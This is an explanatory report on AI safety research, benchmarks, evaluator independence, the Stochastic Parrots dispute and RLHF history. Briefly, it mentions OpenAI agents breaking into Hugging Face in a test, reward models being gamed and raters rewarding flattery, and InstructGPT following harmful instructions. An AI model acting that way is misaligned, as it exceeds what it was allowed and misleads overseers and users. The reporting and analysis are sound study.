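A citation count also cannot show whether any developer changed a model. A company can adopt a university's finding without citing it, and may never publish an internal test that stops a launch. Publication habits also change. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention reports that it was withholding research for competitive reasons. The fall may reflect more secrecy, less research, or the laboratory's growing role in building products.

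### The harms that few people study

Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to eight kinds of risk or high-stakes setting, to see whether researchers were studying what happens once people use the models. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
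| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive design | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

Together these areas account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. No paper dealt with chatbot addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over such harms. Only four papers in the database covered moderation and filtering, which developers rely on every day.

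The 4% is a share of all generative AI research, including work on making models faster or more capable, so these areas make up a larger share of safety research. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words. Even so, six papers on flattery, persuasion and addictive design are very few for five of the richest companies in the world.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a tradition in safety research of looking for danger in the model itself and focusing mostly on catastrophe. The bottom rows of the table fit the commercial explanation well. Paying customers complain about invented facts and coding errors, and companies published almost as many papers on these faults as the universities did, despite publishing less than half as much overall. Finance fits less well, because banks are valuable customers but the companies published little about finance.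 Perhaps they study such uses privately. The universities have no product to protect, yet their 6% is barely better, so missing data and academic fashion must explain part of the neglect.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers often turn a worry about models into a benchmark. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Only seven are in its top tier, which is for benchmarks that researchers treat as a standard or cite heavily. The code for 137 had gone stale, and 165 test models only in English.

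Benchmark code can stop working if nobody maintains it, because it depends on other software that keeps changing. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 benchmarks published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The benchmarks test whether models invent facts, whether users can get around their safeguards, and whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the available code and gave up on any that still failed after four hours. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. Teams that repair the rest in different ways may end up running slightly different tests, and their published scores would then not be comparable.

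Chu and colleagues also studied which benchmarks become widely used, with citations as a proxy for use. Benchmarks with prominent authors were cited more, as were those whose code ran straight away. Measures of code quality showed no such link. These are correlations from a small sample, but they suggest that a careful benchmark by unknown researchers could easily go unused.

Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Solanke found one "safety score" that measures whether a model withholds forbidden information and another that rates its medical answers. Some refusal tests reward a model for declining harmful requests, while others penalise it for declining harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on the first kind and fail the second. NESSiE, a newer benchmark, deals with this by pairing requests, and a model passes a pair only if it both withholds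 the forbidden information and provides the permitted information. A model that gets each half right 80% of the time could pass anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs, so its pass rate can't be worked out from the two separate scores.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether safety scores rise with general capability. They ran dozens of models through standard capability tests and combined each model's results into a single score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared the ranking of models by this score with the ranking on each safety benchmark. Many of the benchmarks put the models in much the same order. A company can improve its results on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model, and Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

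Users benefit when a more capable model invents fewer facts, but commercial pressure would have produced that improvement anyway. If scores on a benchmark tend to stay flat or get worse as models become more capable, an improvement is better evidence that safety research had some influence, because a company has to do something extra to achieve it.

Developers report results on some outside benchmarks in the documents they publish with their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) and OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) gave results on BBQ, a test of social bias from New York University. Academic work on bias therefore had some effect on what the companies measured, even if they published little bias research of their own. This put little constraint on the companies,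 because they chose which scores to report and did not have to delay a model that did badly.

### Paying the examiners

A developer's published tests may also not cover how it uses a model in-house. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that models inside the laboratories often run without the safeguards on the public versions (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics can also have ties to the companies. Chan had just published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

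Third-party evaluators are supposed to provide a second opinion. Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with them in autumn 2026, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes AI systems that are changing faster than the methods for auditing them.

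AI safety auditors have two main sources of money, and both have drawn criticism. Some auditors charge the developers whose models they grade, an arrangement that *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (The Business Index, 2026) questions. Others depend on philanthropy, much of it from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long worried about human extinction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement.

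Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes professional ties among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. A board member of METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Such overlaps are common in a small, new field, and nobody can evaluate a frontier model well without knowing how the companies work, but people who expect to work for one another have a reason to soften their criticism.

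The Forum has a written standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter rules on disclosure and hiring could close those gaps. It is harder to address Bak-Coleman's objection that an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

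In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would expose trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Some cuts are surely reasonable, since a report could reveal how to get past a safeguard. But readers cannot tell whether a favourable report has had its worst finding removed, which makes even accurate favourable reports less informative.

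METR is the hardest case, because people on both sides of the argument take it seriously. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as an example of the outside evaluators that the company would give employee-like access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

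Social ties and revocable access are separate problems. Even if METR hired only people with no friends in the industry, Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access to the models at any time. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) covers an open letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such access. The letter provides no way to enforce them. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but unlike AI evaluators, those auditors are subject to laws on independence.

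### Working inside or outside

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was worried about irresponsible development across the industry, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which could gain from bad publicity for a rival, but his warning covered OpenAI too.

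This sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not resign.

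David Robinson's complaint was closer to everyday commercial decisions. Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing models, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable.

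OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism could still be right, because a company can add a safeguard after every failure and yet launch products too quickly to prevent the next one.

On 8 October, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies in an open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also claims that the companies have lowered the priority of safety research. Strauss and colleagues' paper counts show that alignment and testing research grew quickly up to March 2025, but they don't measure its share of company budgets or cover later changes. Bengio was also recruiting, since the letter presents LawZero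 as a place for departing staff to go.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives another reason, describing former colleagues who fear that if their companies stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. Individual researchers can reason the same way about their own jobs, but this argument works only if the replacement would be less careful or less able to win an argument with management. A researcher whom the company could easily replace with an equally careful person has little influence to lose by leaving.

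Another objection to staying is that better safety research could speed up the race. In Gan's model, this cancels only part of the benefit, so a safety researcher inside a company would still reduce the danger. The result would be worse if managers used the research mainly to justify launches they would otherwise postpone.

Benton left Anthropic for METR. He believes that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that the public will not support restraint unless it can see what the companies are doing. Evaluators can show the public some of this. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Benton cites the break-in as a sign of worse to come. But METR can examine the companies' unreleased models only while the companies allow it.

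## The 2021 warning against ever larger models

Google's ethical AI team lost its two leaders in a dispute that began with a paper asking whether language models could be too big. The question affected Google's main business, because by 2020 its search engine already used a language model, BERT. OpenAI had just released the much larger GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as its first GPT model two years earlier. Developers were getting better results by making models bigger, and the paper urged them to reconsider that approach.

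### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier studies and contains no new experiments. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They wrote the paper with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major.

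Large models take a lot of electricity to train. Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues argued that people in places such as the Maldives would suffer the effects of climate change while developers built few large models for their languages.

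The 284-tonne figure turned out to be far too high. David Patterson and colleagues, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), recalculated it as 3.2 tonnes, but they also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes. The largest models therefore did pollute more than the 284-tonne example suggested.

Bender and colleagues were just as worried about the training text, which reflects who writes online and whose writing developers choose to collect. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The developers of one widely used dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which probably removed many pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues also wrote of "documentation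 debt", which builds up when developers collect text without describing it and end up with too much to describe later.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its claim that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to what the words mean. Readers still assume that somebody meant what they are reading. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

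Bender and colleagues asked developers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost, budget for documentation, and collect only as much text as they could document within that budget, but they set no maximum model size. They also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They wanted developers to do all this before building anything, because people find it harder to change course once they are committed to an idea. They acknowledged that models kept improving as they grew, and that this might lead to better captions for deaf people, but they wanted researchers to look for other ways to achieve the same benefits.

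Describing a dataset costs little compared with a large training run. Limiting the dataset to what staff can describe could cost far more, because it would also limit how good the model can become.

### The dispute at Google

Gebru had told Google about the paper early on. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote to her that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The paper passed an internal review, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In late November 2020, an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru a week to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. The anonymous critics who wrote the list thought the paper was too bleak and said that Google had engineered its own uses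 of language models to avoid the problems.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team could cope without her. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

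Dean defended Google's position in an email to staff, which Platformer published with Gebru's email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. But Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates.

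Dean's complaint about efficiency had merit, as the later correction to the 284-tonne figure showed, but authors normally address such complaints by revising the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some work on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. The conference accepted the paper.

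Mitchell's departure is harder to judge. Sources inside Google told Simonite that after Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February. In a statement reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and according to its acknowledgments, some of the seven authors had to remove their names.

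It remains unclear who decided to block the paper or why. One Google employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war between ethics teams, and Gebru had repeatedly clashed with management over its treatment of women and Black staff. A complaint by Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, is clearer evidence of commercial influence because it concerned only a paper's contents. He wrote that company lawyers had changed a different paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's technology.

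Google failed to suppress the argument, and the dispute made famous a paper that Mitchell had expected to seem boring. The dispute probably had a more lasting effect on Google's researchers. Gebru and Mitchell's team had earlier helped persuade the company to limit its face recognition service to public figures and vetted media customers, which gave up potential revenue to Amazon and Microsoft. After the two left, Google told researchers that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

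### Why the advice was expensive

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had shown that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. A company could train small models and extend the trend to estimate how much better a large one would be before paying for it.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, then Google's sister company, revised the estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

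L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting a token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset. If a developer could afford to document only a tenth of its text and threw away the rest, the last term would nearly double.

The formula also showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data for the computing power they used. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted error of 1.99. With about the same computing power, a model a quarter of the size can be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which lowers the predicted error to 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam,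 compared with 60% for Gopher.

The Chinchilla results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. Bender and colleagues were therefore right that models did not need to be so big, but training smaller models well took nearly five times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and that much text would be even harder to document.

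### Smaller models and larger datasets

The leading models nevertheless grew until 2023, then shrank, and have recently grown again. The table below uses estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). For Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it uses the developer's own figure, as reported in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), while Fortune (2026) gives 2.7 trillion parameters.

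| Year | Model | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion |
| 2021 | Switch-C (Google) | 1.6 trillion |
| 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 1.8 trillion |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 200 billion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 405 billion |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion |

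Some of these models, including Switch-C, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need less computing than their total parameter counts suggest.

Erdil argues that models shrank partly because of the Chinchilla results and partly because of the cost of serving customers. After ChatGPT's launch, answering questions became a large share of companies' costs, and small models answer more cheaply. Companies also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Cheap tokens became even more valuable once models began to reason at length before answering.

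Hoffmann's formula implies that a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 14.5 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted error. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and answering takes about two. The smaller model would therefore take about 48% more computation to train than Chinchilla, but each answer would take about a seventh as much, so it would use less computation overall after producing about 2.3 trillion tokens. In February 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, enough to reach that total in under three weeks. Meta made a similar choice that year when it trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

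Bender and colleagues had themselves noted that running a model might eventually cost far more than training it, which would favour models that are cheap to run. Ethics and cost were therefore both reasons to build such models for a while, and the best evidence about which mattered comes from what happened when the two conflicted.

In 2023 Altman predicted "the end of the era" of giant models, The Decoder reported. Two years later OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the company was short of chips, had found cheaper improvements in reasoning, and faced intense pressure to release a better model quickly. The article forecast that pretraining would grow again once new data centres opened. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported that by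 July 2026 several Chinese developers had models with more than a trillion parameters, amid demand for systems that could handle complex reasoning. Developers had kept models small while it saved money, so cost explains the change much better than the 2021 warning does.

Developers also adopted filtered data, mostly because it improves models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 7 billion tokens of carefully selected or artificial text. It solved 50.6% of a standard set of programming problems, more than many much larger models. The result supports the idea that careful selection can replace volume, but Microsoft chose text for its educational value, not for fair representation.

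Some developers do filter training data for safety. OpenAI removed text on hazardous biology from the data used to train gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that such filtering could add less than 1% to the computation needed for training without harming a model's general abilities. A company therefore gives up very little by filtering this way, although this filtering addresses weapons and not the social biases that Bender and colleagues described.

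OpenAI described the sources of GPT-3's training data in outline, but its GPT-4 report withheld the model's size and the construction of its dataset, citing both competition and safety. Companies have done much more to document finished models. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short accounts of where a model works well and where it fails. Google's cloud division adopted them, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish longer documents of this kind with their major models. A model card can reassure customers without disclosing a full list of training texts, which could help competitors and copyright lawyers.

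### BLOOM and the public alternative

Other researchers tried to build a large model more openly. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a year-long project with more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, as WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns* (2022) describes. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, a billion more than GPT-3, so the project did not follow the advice on size.

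Few organisations could afford a model that large. BigScience used Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million, and the final training run took 117 days. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, which helped keep emissions low. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues (2022) estimated that generating the electricity for the run emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a twentieth of the figure for GPT-3.

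BigScience took more care over its training text than over the size of its model. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of the text. The rest came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language. A separate group designed a data governance system in which institutions could keep custody of their texts and set conditions on their use. Thomas Wolf, one of the project's leaders, told reporters that outsiders could not examine GPT-3's data in the same way.

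Anyone could download BLOOM and use it commercially, but its licence prohibited uses such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone would commit a crime. Since BigScience could not recall downloaded copies, enforcement depended on the threat of legal action.

BLOOM performed poorly for its size. It scored 39% on MMLU when Bloomberg's researchers tested it in 2023, compared with a published 44% for GPT-3 and 25% for guessing. Meta's LLaMA, released that February, scored 47% with only 13 billion parameters. BigScience had started BLOOM's final training run 18 days before Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla results. It trained the model on 366 billion tokens, about a tenth of what the later rule of thumb suggests, and those tokens were divided among many languages. BLOOM's low score is therefore weak evidence that careful data collection harms a model.

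Researchers used BLOOM to study multilingual models, and Bloomberg based the design of its finance model on it. Product developers who wanted open weights mostly chose Llama and, later, Chinese models.

More recent public models are smaller and are trained on much more text. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages and excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even text collected before the opt-out. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the parameters, training text and code for its OLMo models. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters.

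Developers may be able to respect opt-outs without making their models much worse. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues found that doing so made almost no difference to the general knowledge of small test models, though it hurt their performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Apertus and OLMo show that a developer can document its data and still produce a useful model, but in 2026 neither leads even the open-weight field, where Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

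### Whether the models understand

Many critics objected most to the word "parrots". Michael Lissack's *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) attacked the paper but agreed that careless use of language models could do harm. The deeper disagreement is about an argument that Bender and Alexander Koller made in 2020.

They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to reply in place of one of them. It copes with small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a stick, and the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered bears or sticks. *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023) shows a reply that GPT-2 gave to this message: "You're not going to get away with this!"

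Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. For Bender, that would not prove understanding, because it is the reader who makes sense of a reply. The training text also contains plenty of advice about bears, so good answers alone cannot show whether chatbots understand.

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of about 1.7%. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

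Bender and colleagues had written that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in any model of the world. Li's experiment is strong evidence against the claim about a model of the world, at least for a 64-square board, but it does not address communicative intent.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds that language models have developed coding abilities without being explicitly trained to, and that their structured internal knowledge is hard to reconcile with mere parroting. Developers have also gone beyond text prediction by training models on images and on whether the models' code runs. The claim that language models only rearrange the forms of words now looks wrong.

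The practical warnings mostly still hold despite that mistake, because a model that understands its training text can still learn the prejudices in it. Better models may also make misplaced trust more likely. In 2023 Bender argued that a chatbot used for search is "arguably more dangerous" when it is right 95% of the time than when it is right 70% of the time. When people asked how it felt to see the paper's predictions come true, Bender answered that they had been warnings rather than predictions. But the authors had not foreseen how enthusiastic the public would be about synthetic text.

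## Learning from human feedback, a safety method that became the product

Less than a year after Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned against ever larger models, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developed by researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Before the end of 2022, OpenAI had also used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Using the method mostly served both safety and profit, so it is hard to say how much credit the safety research deserves.

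### Backflips and summaries

In reinforcement learning, a video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well an egg has been scrambled. A program that maximises a poor formula may score highly while doing something its designers didn't want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to the wider fear that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

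Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward, so no one had to write a formula for it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. Christiano later recalled that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 had thought training on human judgments was impractical.

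*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's descriptive writing to the original's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, because even with 60,000 comparisons the models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some contractors may have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

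A year later, the same group supervised its contractors more closely and got much better summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on examples, the figure was 43%. Some of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that long-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated the work, since a summariser's mistakes are easy to spot but those of more powerful systems might not be. The results also gave any company that sold text a commercial reason to adopt the method.

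### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which could handle the requests OpenAI's customers typed. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields many pairs (nine answers make 36), and a separate network, the reward model, learns from them to give any answer a score, r. If a person preferred answer A to answer B for prompt x, training reduces

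loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer A. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

Suppose a customer asks for a two-sentence summary. Answer A has two sentences, answer B has five, and the contractor prefers A. An untrained reward model might score A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. These scores imply a 31% chance that A is preferred, which gives a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If the two scores were swapped, the predicted probability would rise to 69% and the loss would fall to 0.37.

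In the last step, the language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores them. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Without it, the model could find strange text that the reward model scores highly only because it never saw anything like it.

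Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If answer A has 50 tokens and training makes each of them 2.5 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.02 × 50 × log 2.5, or about 0.92. That reduces A's reward from 1.2 to 0.28, less than the 0.4 that B gets if its probability has not changed, so training should stop raising A's probability before that point. The penalty is still weak. A's odds relative to B could grow by a factor of e⁴⁰, more than 10¹⁷, before the penalty cancelled A's advantage of 0.8. The finished model therefore depends heavily on the reward model's scores, including its mistakes. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and raters can also reward flattery without meaning to.

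### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The comparisons below are between versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3.

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
| --- | --- |
| Overall quality, both at 175 billion parameters | Raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time |
| Invented facts in tasks such as summarising | 21%, down from 41% |
| Toxic text after a request to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without that request | About the same |
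| Toxic text after a request for it | Much more |
| Social bias | No significant improvement |

In 2022, the part of "alignment" that worked best was training models to follow instructions, which was also the part customers would pay for. InstructGPT did what people asked, so it was safer only if they asked for something safe. OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting the training data, and it reversed that order only for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

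Learning from human feedback also took little computation. The two training runs behind the largest InstructGPT used about 1.8% as much as GPT-3's pretraining. The smallest version was far cheaper to run than GPT-3, so a company could in principle please customers more while spending less. Training on customers' own prompts also helped. Raters preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, 78% and 79% of the time respectively. These collections mostly contained tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mainly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

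RLHF carried an alignment tax. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and common sense (HellaSwag), and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The revised model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on translation and both reading tests. Raters liked the revised model about as much as the earlier version.

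They cared about the tax because a method that makes models less capable "might not see adoption". Anthropic was studying the same problem. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) included experiments on alignment taxes. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF hurt small models on many tests, but that their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did as well as before or better. The tax had nearly disappeared for large models, which were the ones companies most wanted to sell.

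OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its API customers in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first time the company had used its alignment research in its product, and described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The company credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output. It also said that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

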